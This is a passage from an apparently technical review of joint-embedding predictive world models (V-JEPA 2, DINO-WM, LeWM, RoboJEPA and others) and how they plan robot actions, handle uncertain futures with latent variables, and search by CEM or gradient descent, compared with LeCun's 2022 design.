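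2. An encoder with up to 1 billion parameters turns the remaining blocks into vectors.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these vectors and markers for the positions of the missing blocks. It outputs a predicted vector for each missing block.
4. A second encoder turns the complete clip into target vectors. Its weights are a slow running average of the first encoder's weights.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

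The loss is

$$\| P(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta_y$ stands for the position markers, $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$ is its averaged copy and $P$ is the predictor. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors, and sg marks a fixed target, as in TD-MPC2's loss.

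The averaging and the fixed target are meant to prevent collapse, in place of the regularized training that LeCun preferred in 2022. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) object in *LeWorldModel* that training with averaging does not in general minimize any well-defined quantity, so little theory explains why it works.

It works well in practice. Assran's team froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it. On Something-Something v2, a set of clips that mostly differ in their motion, the classifier was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for one trained on DINOv2, a strong image encoder. In another test, the system used video of people cooking to predict what they would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell for predictions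 further ahead.

### From video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 can predict what is missing from a clip, but it has no input for actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, with about 300 million parameters. They trained it on under 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm from DROID, a public dataset. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team used no labels for the task, reward or success.

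The new predictor takes the representation of each frame, the state of the gripper, and the action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The state is seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action is the change in those numbers by the next frame. A second term in the loss trains the predictor to predict two steps in a row from its own output, so that errors build up more slowly during planning.

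To control the arm, the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the representation of a goal image. The energy is the L1 distance between the two. As in Mode-2, the arm carries out only the first action before the system plans again.

The team tested the same trained model in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, using one uncalibrated camera and running ten trials per task in each. One baseline was Octo, a vision-language-action model already pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories, which the team fine-tuned on all of DROID. The other was Cosmos, a video generator that the team fine-tuned on DROID and used as a world model for planning.

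| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, mean of both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% | not reported |
| Reach while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
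| Pick and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

For pick-and-place, the team gave the model intermediate goal images. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. People had therefore already done part of the planning, such as working out that the arm must grasp a cup before moving it. The trials do show that a model trained mostly on internet video, with a few dozen hours of robot data, can move an arm from one goal image to the next in a room that wasn't in its training data.

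The individual percentages are rough. Picking and placing the box succeeded more often than grasping it, even though picking it up requires grasping it. The different goal images or the small number of trials may explain this. The comparison with Cosmos reflects speed as well as accuracy, because Cosmos generates video so slowly that its planner could try only a tenth as many action sequences.

The most practical limitation Assran and colleagues report is sensitivity to the camera's position. The model isn't told which way the robot's axes point, so it has to infer this from the image, often without seeing the robot's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one reaching test, the energy was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about half the correct length. Replanning can correct this error. Longer tasks are harder because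 prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The model also needs a picture of the goal, which a user in a real kitchen would seldom have.

### Borrowing a state space or learning one

V-JEPA 2-AC plans in the representation space of an encoder that was trained first and then frozen. The representations can't collapse while the predictor trains, because the frozen encoder keeps the targets fixed. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same approach with DINOv2 as the encoder. Its model represents each frame as a grid of vectors, one per image patch, and learns from recorded trajectories how the grid changes with the robot's actions.

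The researchers tested DINO-WM on six simulated tasks and compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which they trained on the same recordings without rewards. In Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials and DreamerV3 in 30%. TD-MPC2 scored zero on this task and on the three others for which the researchers measured success rates. This fits the view that TD-MPC2 depends on reward to keep its representation informative.

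When Zhou and colleagues replaced the grid with a single vector from a DINO encoder for the whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%, probably because one vector loses too much information about where things are. Even the full model reached only 34% when pushing shapes it had not seen in training. If a frozen encoder leaves out something the task needs, training the predictor cannot recover it.

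The alternative, which is closer to LeCun's proposal, is to train the encoder and predictor together from pixels. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, did this with PLDM. They prevented collapse with terms based on VICReg and with another network that has to recover the action from successive states. Their agent is a dot that moves through mazes seen from above. With good training data in a two-room maze, PLDM reached the goal in 80% of trials, which was worse than all five model-free methods they tested. But it generalized best of the six to mazes with new layouts. Reversing the sign of the cost also made the dot avoid a place instead of seeking it, with no retraining, which is a small example of the single world model for many tasks that LeCun wanted.

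PLDM's loss has seven terms, and someone has to find the right weights for them. LeWorldModel, or LeWM, has only two terms:

$$L = \| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. The second, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of latent states $Z$ towards a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when each state has 192 numbers, so SIGReg projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a Gaussian. A constant representation would fail this test badly. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs tuning, and LeWM uses neither an averaged encoder nor fixed targets.

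LeWM has about 5 million parameters in its encoder and 10 million in its predictor, and it trains in a few hours on one GPU. Maes and colleagues found that it outperformed DINO-WM on Push-T and on controlling a two-joint arm, but did slightly worse on moving a cube in a three-dimensional scene. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reran LeWM and PLDM under the same conditions. LeWM scored higher on Push-T (85% to 76%), the two-joint arm (80% to 64%) and the cube (64% to 57%), but much lower in the two-room maze (75% to 94%). Maes and colleagues suspect that the maze is too simple for SIGReg. A dot's position needs only two numbers, and spreading them evenly over 192 dimensions may distort the representation.

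LeWM's training comes closest to what LeCun described in 2022, with one loss term that makes embeddings predictable and another that keeps them informative. But LeWM has worked only in simple simulations, and the systems that control real robot arms rely on frozen encoders.

### What a larger predictor buys

*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) tests whether the predictor improves with size. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2. Their data came from 12 robot platforms and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had.

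They measured how far the predicted representations were from the real ones over nine steps in scenes the models had not seen. The lowest error at each level of training compute $C$ followed the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants and $E$ is the error that more compute can't remove. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models closely. It also showed that the largest models were already near $E$. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data, since larger models alone would gain little.

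In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a clear order as training compute grew. Reaching a position needed about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and moving while holding an object needed about three times as many. Success at getting around an obstacle rose sharply at around $10^{21}$ operations, and success at pushing an object towards a target at around $10^{22}$. The obstacle task also required a change to the last stage of training, so that the models practised predicting ten steps ahead and not just two. Before that change, larger models often did no better than smaller ones.

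On a real Franka arm, the planner used two cameras, one beside the arm and one on its wrist, and its goal was given as a single image of the final state. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$, which received written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues present the $\pi_{0.5}$ results as context rather than a fair comparison, because the goals and training differed.

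In the 2025 results, V-JEPA 2-AC completed 50 to 80% of its pick-and-place trials, compared with the 27% here, despite having a far smaller predictor and much less robot data. The objects and scoring differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the intermediate images that people supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC.

### Do the models capture how things move?

A planner that checks the camera after every action can succeed with a fairly poor model, so success rates are only a limited measure of what the model has learned. A more direct method is to train a linear function to estimate a physical quantity from the latent state. Maes and colleagues did this for the angle of the block in Push-T. The correlation between the true and estimated angles was 0.98 for DINO-WM, 0.90 for LeWM and 0.75 for PLDM.

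LeWM was also evaluated with a test adapted from developmental psychology, in which researchers show infants impossible events and look for signs of surprise. For a world model, surprise is the gap between the predicted and the observed next state. When an object jumped to a random place, LeWM's surprise rose sharply in all three environments. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. LeWM thus seems more sensitive to where objects are than to what they look like, which is desirable for planning.

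In an August 2026 test, slight random noise in the camera images sharply reduced LeWM's planning success, although an encoder that drops irrelevant detail, as LeCun intended, should ignore such noise. An, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* that success fell by 75 percentage points on Push-T, 41 on the two-joint arm, 26 in the two-room maze and 22 on the cube.

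An and colleagues test a model by running it forward from a short history of images and from a noisy copy of that history, with the same actions, and measuring how far apart the two predicted futures end up. This distance sets an upper limit on how much the noise can change the model's prediction error. A collapsed model also produces a small distance, because it predicts the same future for everything, so they also check that different situations lead to different predictions. When they trained LeWM without SIGReg, it looked extremely resistant to noise, but it failed this second check and reached the goal in only a third of trials.

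Training on noisy images recovered much of the lost performance. The encoder probably hadn't learned to ignore noise because the original simulated images had none. Predicting representations lets an encoder discard irrelevant detail, but apparently only the kinds that vary in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues found that LeWM's predictions hardly differed when they gave it the same past with different actions. This problem matters even more for control, because a planner can't choose well between actions that seem to lead to the same place. Their model, Delta-JEPA, replaces SIGReg with a network trained to predict the action from the difference between two successive latent states, $z_{t+1} - z_t$. This also prevents collapse, since the difference between collapsed states would be zero and contain no information about the action. Success rose from 64% to 79% on the cube and from 75%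 to 100% in the two-room maze.

All these are tests of particular models. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, instead proved when training of this kind must recover the true state of the world. LeJEPA is the method from which LeWM took SIGReg. It pulls together the representations of two related views, such as successive moments, while keeping the overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose that the world has hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that they change according to

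$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $z$ and the noise $\eta$ are independent Gaussians and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The camera turns $z$ into an image in some complicated way. Klindt and his co-authors proved that the best possible encoder undoes this and returns $z$ exactly, except for a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each component of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of its total variance. The correlation between successive moments is then $w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \ldots$. Because $\rho$ is less than 1, any variance in the nonlinear parts lowers the correlation, so training removes it. The paper also proves the converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and unchanging statistics, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian.

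Real behaviour seldom follows a Gaussian process. Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the arm's poses came from the Gaussian process, the representation explained 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the poses came from recordings of an agent pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%, although the arm and the rendering were the same. An agent pursuing goals visits only a small part of the possible states, and its movements are far from random. This complicates the aim of having machines learn by watching, because most video of people and robots shows purposeful behaviour. LeWM still plans fairly well for the same kind of arm after learning from such recordings, but nothing guarantees that the model has found the true state.

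The theorem also covers only the encoder, not how the state responds to actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) addresses that question by giving conditions under which a JEPA that receives actions can recover each hidden variable separately.

### Measured against the 2022 design

By the functional standard, JEPA systems have both perception and a world model. The hardest task supporting this judgment requires a robot to pick up an object from a table and place it elsewhere. The robot has modest success when given only a picture of the end result.

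By the specification standard, the world model clearly meets the requirement to predict representations. Gradients can also flow from the energy back to the actions, although these planners mostly search by sampling. The requirement to learn mainly from observation is only half met. The million hours of video trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, but the predictor trained on the same video plays no part in controlling the arm. V-JEPA 2-AC starts with a new predictor, which learns how states change entirely from robot recordings with actions. PLDM and LeWM need a recorded action for every time step in their training data.

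LeCun also wanted the world model to fill in what the sensors currently miss. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor trained to do this for missing blocks of a clip, but V-JEPA 2-AC replaces it with a new one. If the gripper hides the cup, the new predictor can still use earlier frames, but no step in the control loop estimates what is behind the gripper. A version of RoboJEPA that predicts three camera views at once comes a little closer. Its predictions of the wrist camera's view included details visible from the side cameras, though Zholus and colleagues used it to generate images, not to control a robot.

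Perception also falls short because each encoder here computes the same representation of a scene whatever the goal is. In the 2022 design, the configurator prepares the encoder for the task, so a robot looking for a cup would represent the scene differently from one wiping the table. Sensory input is also limited. V-JEPA 2-AC uses one camera and the state of the gripper, RoboJEPA uses two cameras on its real arm, and none of these systems uses touch or sound.

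The largest gap in the world model is that each of these predictors predicts only one next state per action. A cup pushed to the edge of a table may stay or fall, but the planner gets only one of those futures or a blend of the two.

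## Latent variables for futures that cannot be predicted exactly

Suppose that half the drivers in the training data turn left at a fork in the road and half turn right. Let the car's sideways position a few seconds later be −1 on the left branch and +1 on the right. A predictor that has to answer with one number $g$, and trains on squared error, has an average loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2 = g^2 + 1$$

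The loss is lowest at $g = 0$, on the grass between the two roads. If 70% of drivers turn right, the best prediction moves to 0.4, where there is still no road. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that, under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible futures. Under absolute error, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, the best prediction in the 70% case is +1, which is on a real road but leaves out the left branch. A larger network would not help, because a single prediction can't describe both roads.

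A JEPA avoids part of this problem when its encoder drops details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves. It still has to represent the other car's turn, because a driver waiting to pull out needs to know where that car might go.

### An extra input for what the past leaves open

LeCun proposes giving the predictor a third input, the latent variable $z[t]$, so that $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t], z[t])$. During training, a regularizer $R(z)$ penalizes the information in $z$. If $z$ can take only $K$ values, at most $K$ futures can have zero prediction error for a given present.

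During planning the next state is unknown, so the agent samples $z$ from the distribution $p(z) \propto e^{-R(z)}$. Values that carried a small penalty in training therefore come up most often. The distribution can also depend on the current state, so that a flashing indicator makes one branch likelier. The agent then looks for actions with a low average cost, or with a low combination of average and variance if it should avoid risk. One way to write this for $N$ samples is

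$$J(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(a, z_i) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i\, F(a, z_i)$$

where $F$ is the total cost of one imagined future and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

The number of possible futures soon becomes too large to check them all. With $k$ values of $z$ per step, there are $k^t$ trajectories after $t$ steps, so 4 values over 10 steps give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ trajectories for each action sequence. A planner that compares 4,500 action sequences per decision would have to predict 4.7 billion trajectories. LeCun suggests pruning the tree of trajectories, as game programs do, or sampling from it. Sampling takes much less computation but can miss rare events. If an accident has a 1% probability, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

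The main JEPA planners have no such input. Leaving aside details such as the gripper reading in V-JEPA 2-AC, the predictors of V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM all have the form

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_{\le t}, a_t)$$

and train towards the one future in the recording. (LeWM's equations do contain the letter $z$, but there it stands for the state itself.)

### Learning $z$ from video without actions

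Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a predictor with a latent variable on a large collection of YouTube videos. The team, which includes LeCun, used a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and no action labels. An inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers what happened between two moments, takes the representations of the present and next frames and outputs $z$, a vector of 128 numbers. The predictor then has to get from the past to the next frame with the help of $z$:

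$$L = \| s_{t+1} - p(s_{0:t}, z_t) \|_1 + R(z_t), \qquad z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The network $g$ does in one pass what LeCun described as a search for the best $z$. Since it sees the answer, it could simply pass the whole next frame through $z$. The team compared three ways to prevent this, all of which LeCun had listed in 2022:

- Sparsity penalizes the sum of the absolute values in $z$, so that most of them stay near zero. Further terms, based on VICReg, stop $z$ from shrinking altogether or using only a few of its components.
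- Noise makes $g$ output a probability distribution $q$ for $z$. The penalty is $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1))$, which measures how far $q$ is from a standard Gaussian. A larger $\beta$ leaves less room for information.
- Quantization replaces $z$ with an entry from a learned list of between 16 and 32,768 codes.

Sparsity and noise worked better than quantization on ordinary video. Changing the strength of the penalty could move the prediction error anywhere between that of a model with an unrestricted $z$ and that of a model with no $z$. Quantized models stayed close to the model with no $z$. When a man walked into a room, the sparse and noisy versions predicted a recognizable person, though without the exact colour of his shirt. The quantized version produced something closer to a blob.

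To check whether $z$ was copying the next frame, Garrido and colleagues spliced unrelated videos together. The prediction error for the frame after the cut at least doubled in every model they tested, whereas a model that copied would have predicted that frame as easily as any other. They also took the values of $z$ from a video of a man walking left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. The ball stopped and moved left. In a scene with two people, only the person closest to the original walker's position started to move. The latent variable seems to describe a movement at a certain place in the camera's view, whatever object is there.

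To use the model for planning, the team trained a small controller that turns a known robot action and the current representation into a value of $z$. The planner then searched for robot actions that would lead to a goal image three steps later. The team tested the planner on recorded videos of a real Franka arm, without running the plans on the arm. They measured the distance between the total movement the planner chose and the movement in the recording.

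| Limit on $z$ | Error with little information in $z$ | Medium | Much information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 33 cm | 18 cm | 13 cm |
| Noise | 49 cm | 11 cm | 10 cm |
| Quantization | 18 cm | not reported | 14 cm |

V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained on robot actions from the start, had an error of 15 cm on the same test. The best earlier model built on V-JEPA 2 had an error of 5 cm, and a latent-action model came close, at 6 cm, when its training data also included robot video. Quantization worked much better here than on ordinary video, probably because arm movements are simple enough to represent with a list of codes.

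Here, unlike in V-JEPA 2-AC, the predictor trained on internet video also does the planning, and only the small controller needs recorded robot actions. This is much closer to LeCun's requirement that the world model learn mainly from observation.

### A choice for the agent or a choice for the world

The latent variable in this planner nevertheless does nothing about uncertainty. With $c$ for the controller, the prediction during planning is

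$$\hat{s}_{i+1} = p(\hat{s}_i, c(a_i, \hat{s}_i))$$

For a given state and action, the controller outputs one value of $z$, so the model still predicts only one future for each plan. The latent variable replaces the action, leaving no separate input to represent what another driver might do. Garrido and colleagues write that a stochastic environment needs a model of the form $f(s_{0:t}, a_t, z_t)$, with the action and the latent variable as separate inputs.

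LeCun sees "no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable", since the actor has to explore both, but a planner has to treat them differently. It can choose the action with the lowest cost, but it has to average the cost over the possible values of the latent variable $z$, or assume the worst value if it faces an opponent. If it also chose the $z$ with the lowest cost, it would pull out at a junction on the assumption that an approaching car would turn away.

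A $z$ learned from ordinary video mixes these two roles. It covers the steps of the person holding the camera, which an agent in that position could control, and strangers walking into the room, which the agent could not control. The values are also hard to sample. Garrido and colleagues compared the inferred values with random draws from the distribution that each penalty was meant to produce. The two sets overlapped when $z$ carried little information but were easy to tell apart when it carried much, and the models with the more informative $z$ had the lowest planning errors. The researchers call planning directly over these latent variables an open problem.

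### Predictors with several futures

Other researchers have trained JEPAs whose latent variable does stand for uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, has the model predict a probability distribution over future states. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the quantity that VJEPA's training maximizes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I))$$

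This is nearly the same as the noise version of the latent-action loss, but a controller later sets $z$ in the latent-action model, while VJEPA treats $z$ as unknown. Huang tested VJEPA on a toy linear system with a "noisy TV", a strong random signal that is irrelevant to the task. VJEPA learned to ignore the signal, while models that reconstruct their observations did not. This supports the case for predicting representations, but a toy linear system is very far from a robot.

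*Branch-JEPA* comes closer to the fork in the road. Its predictor outputs several future states $u_k$, each with a probability $\pi_k$. For a measured distance $d$ and the real outcome $y$, training minimizes

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, d(u_k, y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l} \pi_k \pi_l\, d(u_k, u_l)$$

The first sum pulls the predictions towards what happened. The second rewards spread, so the model gains nothing by making the same prediction six times. Song and colleagues trained the model on about 190,000 traffic scenes from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The model uses five seconds of traffic to predict six possible paths for one road user over the next six seconds. An average of 5.36 of the six paths were effectively distinct across nearly 25,000 other scenes. The model forecasts traffic but does not plan how to drive.

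*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, October 2026) added a planning test. The model predicts a mixture of Gaussians, each with its own probability, and one component describes a whole trajectory. If the model chose a component separately at each step, the predicted car could go left, then right, then left again. Keeping the same component throughout prevents this and stops the number of trajectories from growing exponentially. Over ten steps, four components give four basic trajectories instead of 1,048,576, each with some random variation. The drawback is that four trajectories cannot cover a drive past ten separate junctions, which has far more possible outcomes.

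The test used a simulated point robot whose path could randomly go above or below an obstacle. Huang gave the same trained model to two planners. The planner that used only the average trajectory collided in 55.6% of runs, because the average could miss the obstacle while one of the possible paths hit it. The planner that averaged the cost over the full mixture collided in 0.25% of runs, and a version that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes collided in 0.16%. A model with a single broad Gaussian also avoided collisions, but its paths were about 25% longer because it had to avoid places the robot would never have gone.

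This is the comparison of average cost and risk that LeCun described, and the result clearly shows why such a comparison is useful. But the model received the robot's state directly instead of encoding camera images, and the world had only one obstacle and two kinds of path.

### Looking for a fridge

The most demanding test of sampled futures in a JEPA planner used RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, where a robot has to drive to a fridge that may be out of view. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) point out in *EpicWorldModel* that a model that makes only one prediction tends to put the fridge where it stood in the training kitchens.

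Their predictor uses flow matching, a method from image generation. Training mixes random noise with the real future states in varying proportions and teaches the network which direction leads from the noise to the states. During planning, the network starts from pure noise, and different noise samples lead to different predicted futures. The noise therefore serves as the latent variable $z$. It needs no penalty to limit the information it carries, because training draws it independently of the future.

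For each action sequence, the planner samples 10 futures and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \| \hat{s}_i - s_{\mathrm{goal}} \|^2 - \beta\, U$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is a predicted final state and $U$ measures how much the predictions differ. LeCun proposed to penalize variance in the cost, but this planner rewards variety in the predicted states, since a part of the kitchen that the model can't predict may contain the fridge. The first term works in the opposite direction. The average squared distance to the goal equals the squared distance from the average prediction plus the spread of the predictions, so averaging alone already counts against uncertain plans.

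| Planner | All 60 runs | Fridge less than half visible at the start | Fridge at least 95% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, one future | 45.0% | 0 of 6 | 10 of 22 |
| Sampled futures, no reward for uncertainty | 71.7% | 1 of 6 | 21 of 22 |
| Sampled futures, with the reward | 80.0% | 5 of 6 | 19 of 22 |

Sampling helped even when the fridge was visible. The reward for uncertainty helped when the fridge was hidden, although six runs are very few. Giving LeWM about three times as many action sequences raised its overall success only to 58.3%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference. A second version of the flow-matching model reached 90.0%. In a harder maze task, where the agent controls a simulated ant with many joints, Feng and colleagues found little advantage over LeWM.

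The kitchen models used a frozen image encoder and learned from 500 human demonstrations with recorded actions. Their samples can reflect only the variety in those demonstrations, so in a very different kitchen they may give little sign that the predictions are wrong. LeCun wanted $z$ to also cover this kind of uncertainty, which comes from too little training data.

As of December 2026, no JEPA planner appears to have compared sampled futures on a physical robot. Other world models are further along. Dreamer's random states already meet the functional standard for representing several futures, and Wang and colleagues note that DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer, learned on a real robot. A planner can also handle risk without comparing many futures. The one in *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning* (2025) predicts the probability that the robot will fail, for example by falling,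 and if that exceeds 0.9, it sets the value of everything later in the plan to zero.

The specification standard is stricter. *EpicWorldModel* takes the three inputs of $\mathrm{Pred}(s, a, z)$ and samples $z$ while planning, but it does not account for risk and needs training data labeled with actions. The latent-action model learns from video without action labels but plans with only one future. To meet LeCun's description, a system would have to learn from such video which changes an agent can cause and which it can only expect.

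## The actor: searching for actions and learning to act without search

In LeCun's design, the actor searches for action sequences with a low predicted cost, tries different values of the latent variable when the future is uncertain, and trains fast policies on the results. JEPA planners routinely search for actions. The kitchen planner of Feng and colleagues also samples several futures for each action sequence, though only in a simulator. Training a policy on the planner's own results is much rarer.

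### The cross-entropy method by hand

Zholus and colleagues' largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, but they still search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which dates from the 1990s. TD-MPC's planner uses a variant of CEM, sampling each new round of action sequences near the best ones from the previous round.

Suppose a point starts at 0 on a line and has three steps to reach 6. Each action shifts the point by some amount, and the cost is the squared distance from 6 after the third step. The planner draws each action from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. In each round, it tries six sequences of three actions and keeps the two with the lowest cost.

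| Round 1: actions | End | Cost | Round 2: actions | End | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5, 2, 1 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 9 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 25 | 2, 2, 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 36 | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 0, −2, 1 | −1 | 49 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 12.25 |
| −1, 1, −2 | −2 | 64 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.25 |

The two best sequences of round 1 have average actions of 2, 1 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. Round 2 samples from bell curves with these averages and standard deviations. Its two best sequences average 2.75, 1.5 and 1, which would take the point to 5.25 at a cost of 0.56. The planner takes the first of these actions, moving the point by 2.75, and plans again from wherever it lands.

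Both survivors of round 2 have a third action of exactly 1, so the standard deviation for that action falls to zero and a third round would only sample 1 again. A search with so few samples can settle too early, which is one reason TD-MPC draws hundreds.

### Gradient descent through the world model

CEM uses the world model only to score sequences. LeCun hoped that planners could also use its derivatives. In the example, the derivative of the cost with respect to each action is

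$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t} = 2(a_0 + a_1 + a_2 - 6)$$

If all three actions start at 0, each derivative is −12. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises every action to 1.2, and the point ends at 3.6. A second step raises them to 1.68, and the point ends at 5.04, where the cost is 0.92. Gradient descent has come nearly as close as CEM after evaluating two sequences instead of twelve. The advantage should grow with longer plans, since one gradient shows how to change every action.

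The line is an easy case because its cost has a single minimum. In Push-T, a small change in the hand's path doesn't move the block unless the hand touches it, so until then the part of the cost that depends on the block is flat. Once they touch, a slightly different point of contact can turn the block the other way and change the cost abruptly. In a maze, if the goal lies behind a wall, the gradient may push the agent against the wall even though it first has to move away from the goal.

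Zhou and colleagues compared planning by CEM and by gradient descent on DINO-WM, with the agent carrying out each plan in full without new observations. CEM succeeded in 80% of trials in a maze and 86% on Push-T, compared with 22% and 28% for gradient descent.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results. It tested CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam (a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable) and an off-the-shelf gradient-free optimizer from the Nevergrad library. CEM with a squared-distance cost did best overall. Adam did best on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the arm could reach its goals by moving steadily closer. On mazes and Push-T, gradient methods did very poorly because they got stuck in local minima. They were also clearly worse than CEM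 on recordings of a real Franka arm. CEM's results depend heavily on the starting distribution and on how many sequences it keeps. The Nevergrad optimizer needed no tuning to match CEM on the real-arm recordings and in simulated kitchens.

The recipe recommended in that study, which LeCun co-authored, uses CEM for every task. The result supports his 2022 warning that gradient search might be difficult in practice.

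### Straightening the path

One way to rescue gradient planning is to change the representation. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, a team that again includes LeCun, point out that an ordinary image encoder turns a simple movement into a winding path through latent space. An agent can then make progress towards its goal while the straight-line distance between its latent state and the goal's grows. They add a penalty on bends to the training loss:

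$$L_{\mathrm{curv}} = 1 - \cos(z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_{t+2} - z_{t+1})$$

The penalty is zero when two successive changes in the latent state point the same way. To explain why this helps, Wang and colleagues analyse a linear world model, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$. How fast gradient descent converges depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the cost's steepest and shallowest curvature. If $A$ differs from the identity matrix by at most $\varepsilon$, then over $K$ steps

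$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

For five steps, the factor in brackets is about 5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and about 140 when it is 0.3. A large condition number means a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent either zigzags or moves slowly. The proof doesn't cover real, nonlinear predictors, but the experimental results are consistent with its conclusion. The table shows how often gradient descent succeeded when the goal was 25 steps away and the agent could not replan.

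| Representation | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, as in DINO-WM | 53% | 35% | 41% | 56% |
| With a small trained network on top | 80% | 44% | 72% | 70% |
| With the trained network and straightening | 91% | 94% | 83% | 77% |

With replanning, the straightened version reached 100%, 100%, 99% and 85%. Much of the improvement came from the small trained network alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary prediction loss, since straighter paths are also easier to predict. The explicit penalty accounted for most of the improvement only in the U-shaped maze. The same frozen model scored 56% on Push-T here and 28% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, so gradient planning also seems sensitive to its setup.

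Distant goals remain a problem. When the goal on Push-T was 50 steps away, success with replanning fell to 24% for the straightened version in the table, slightly below the 27% of unmodified DINO-WM, and the best variant reached only 36%. Straightening also helped CEM, which still succeeded more often than gradient descent but took much longer.

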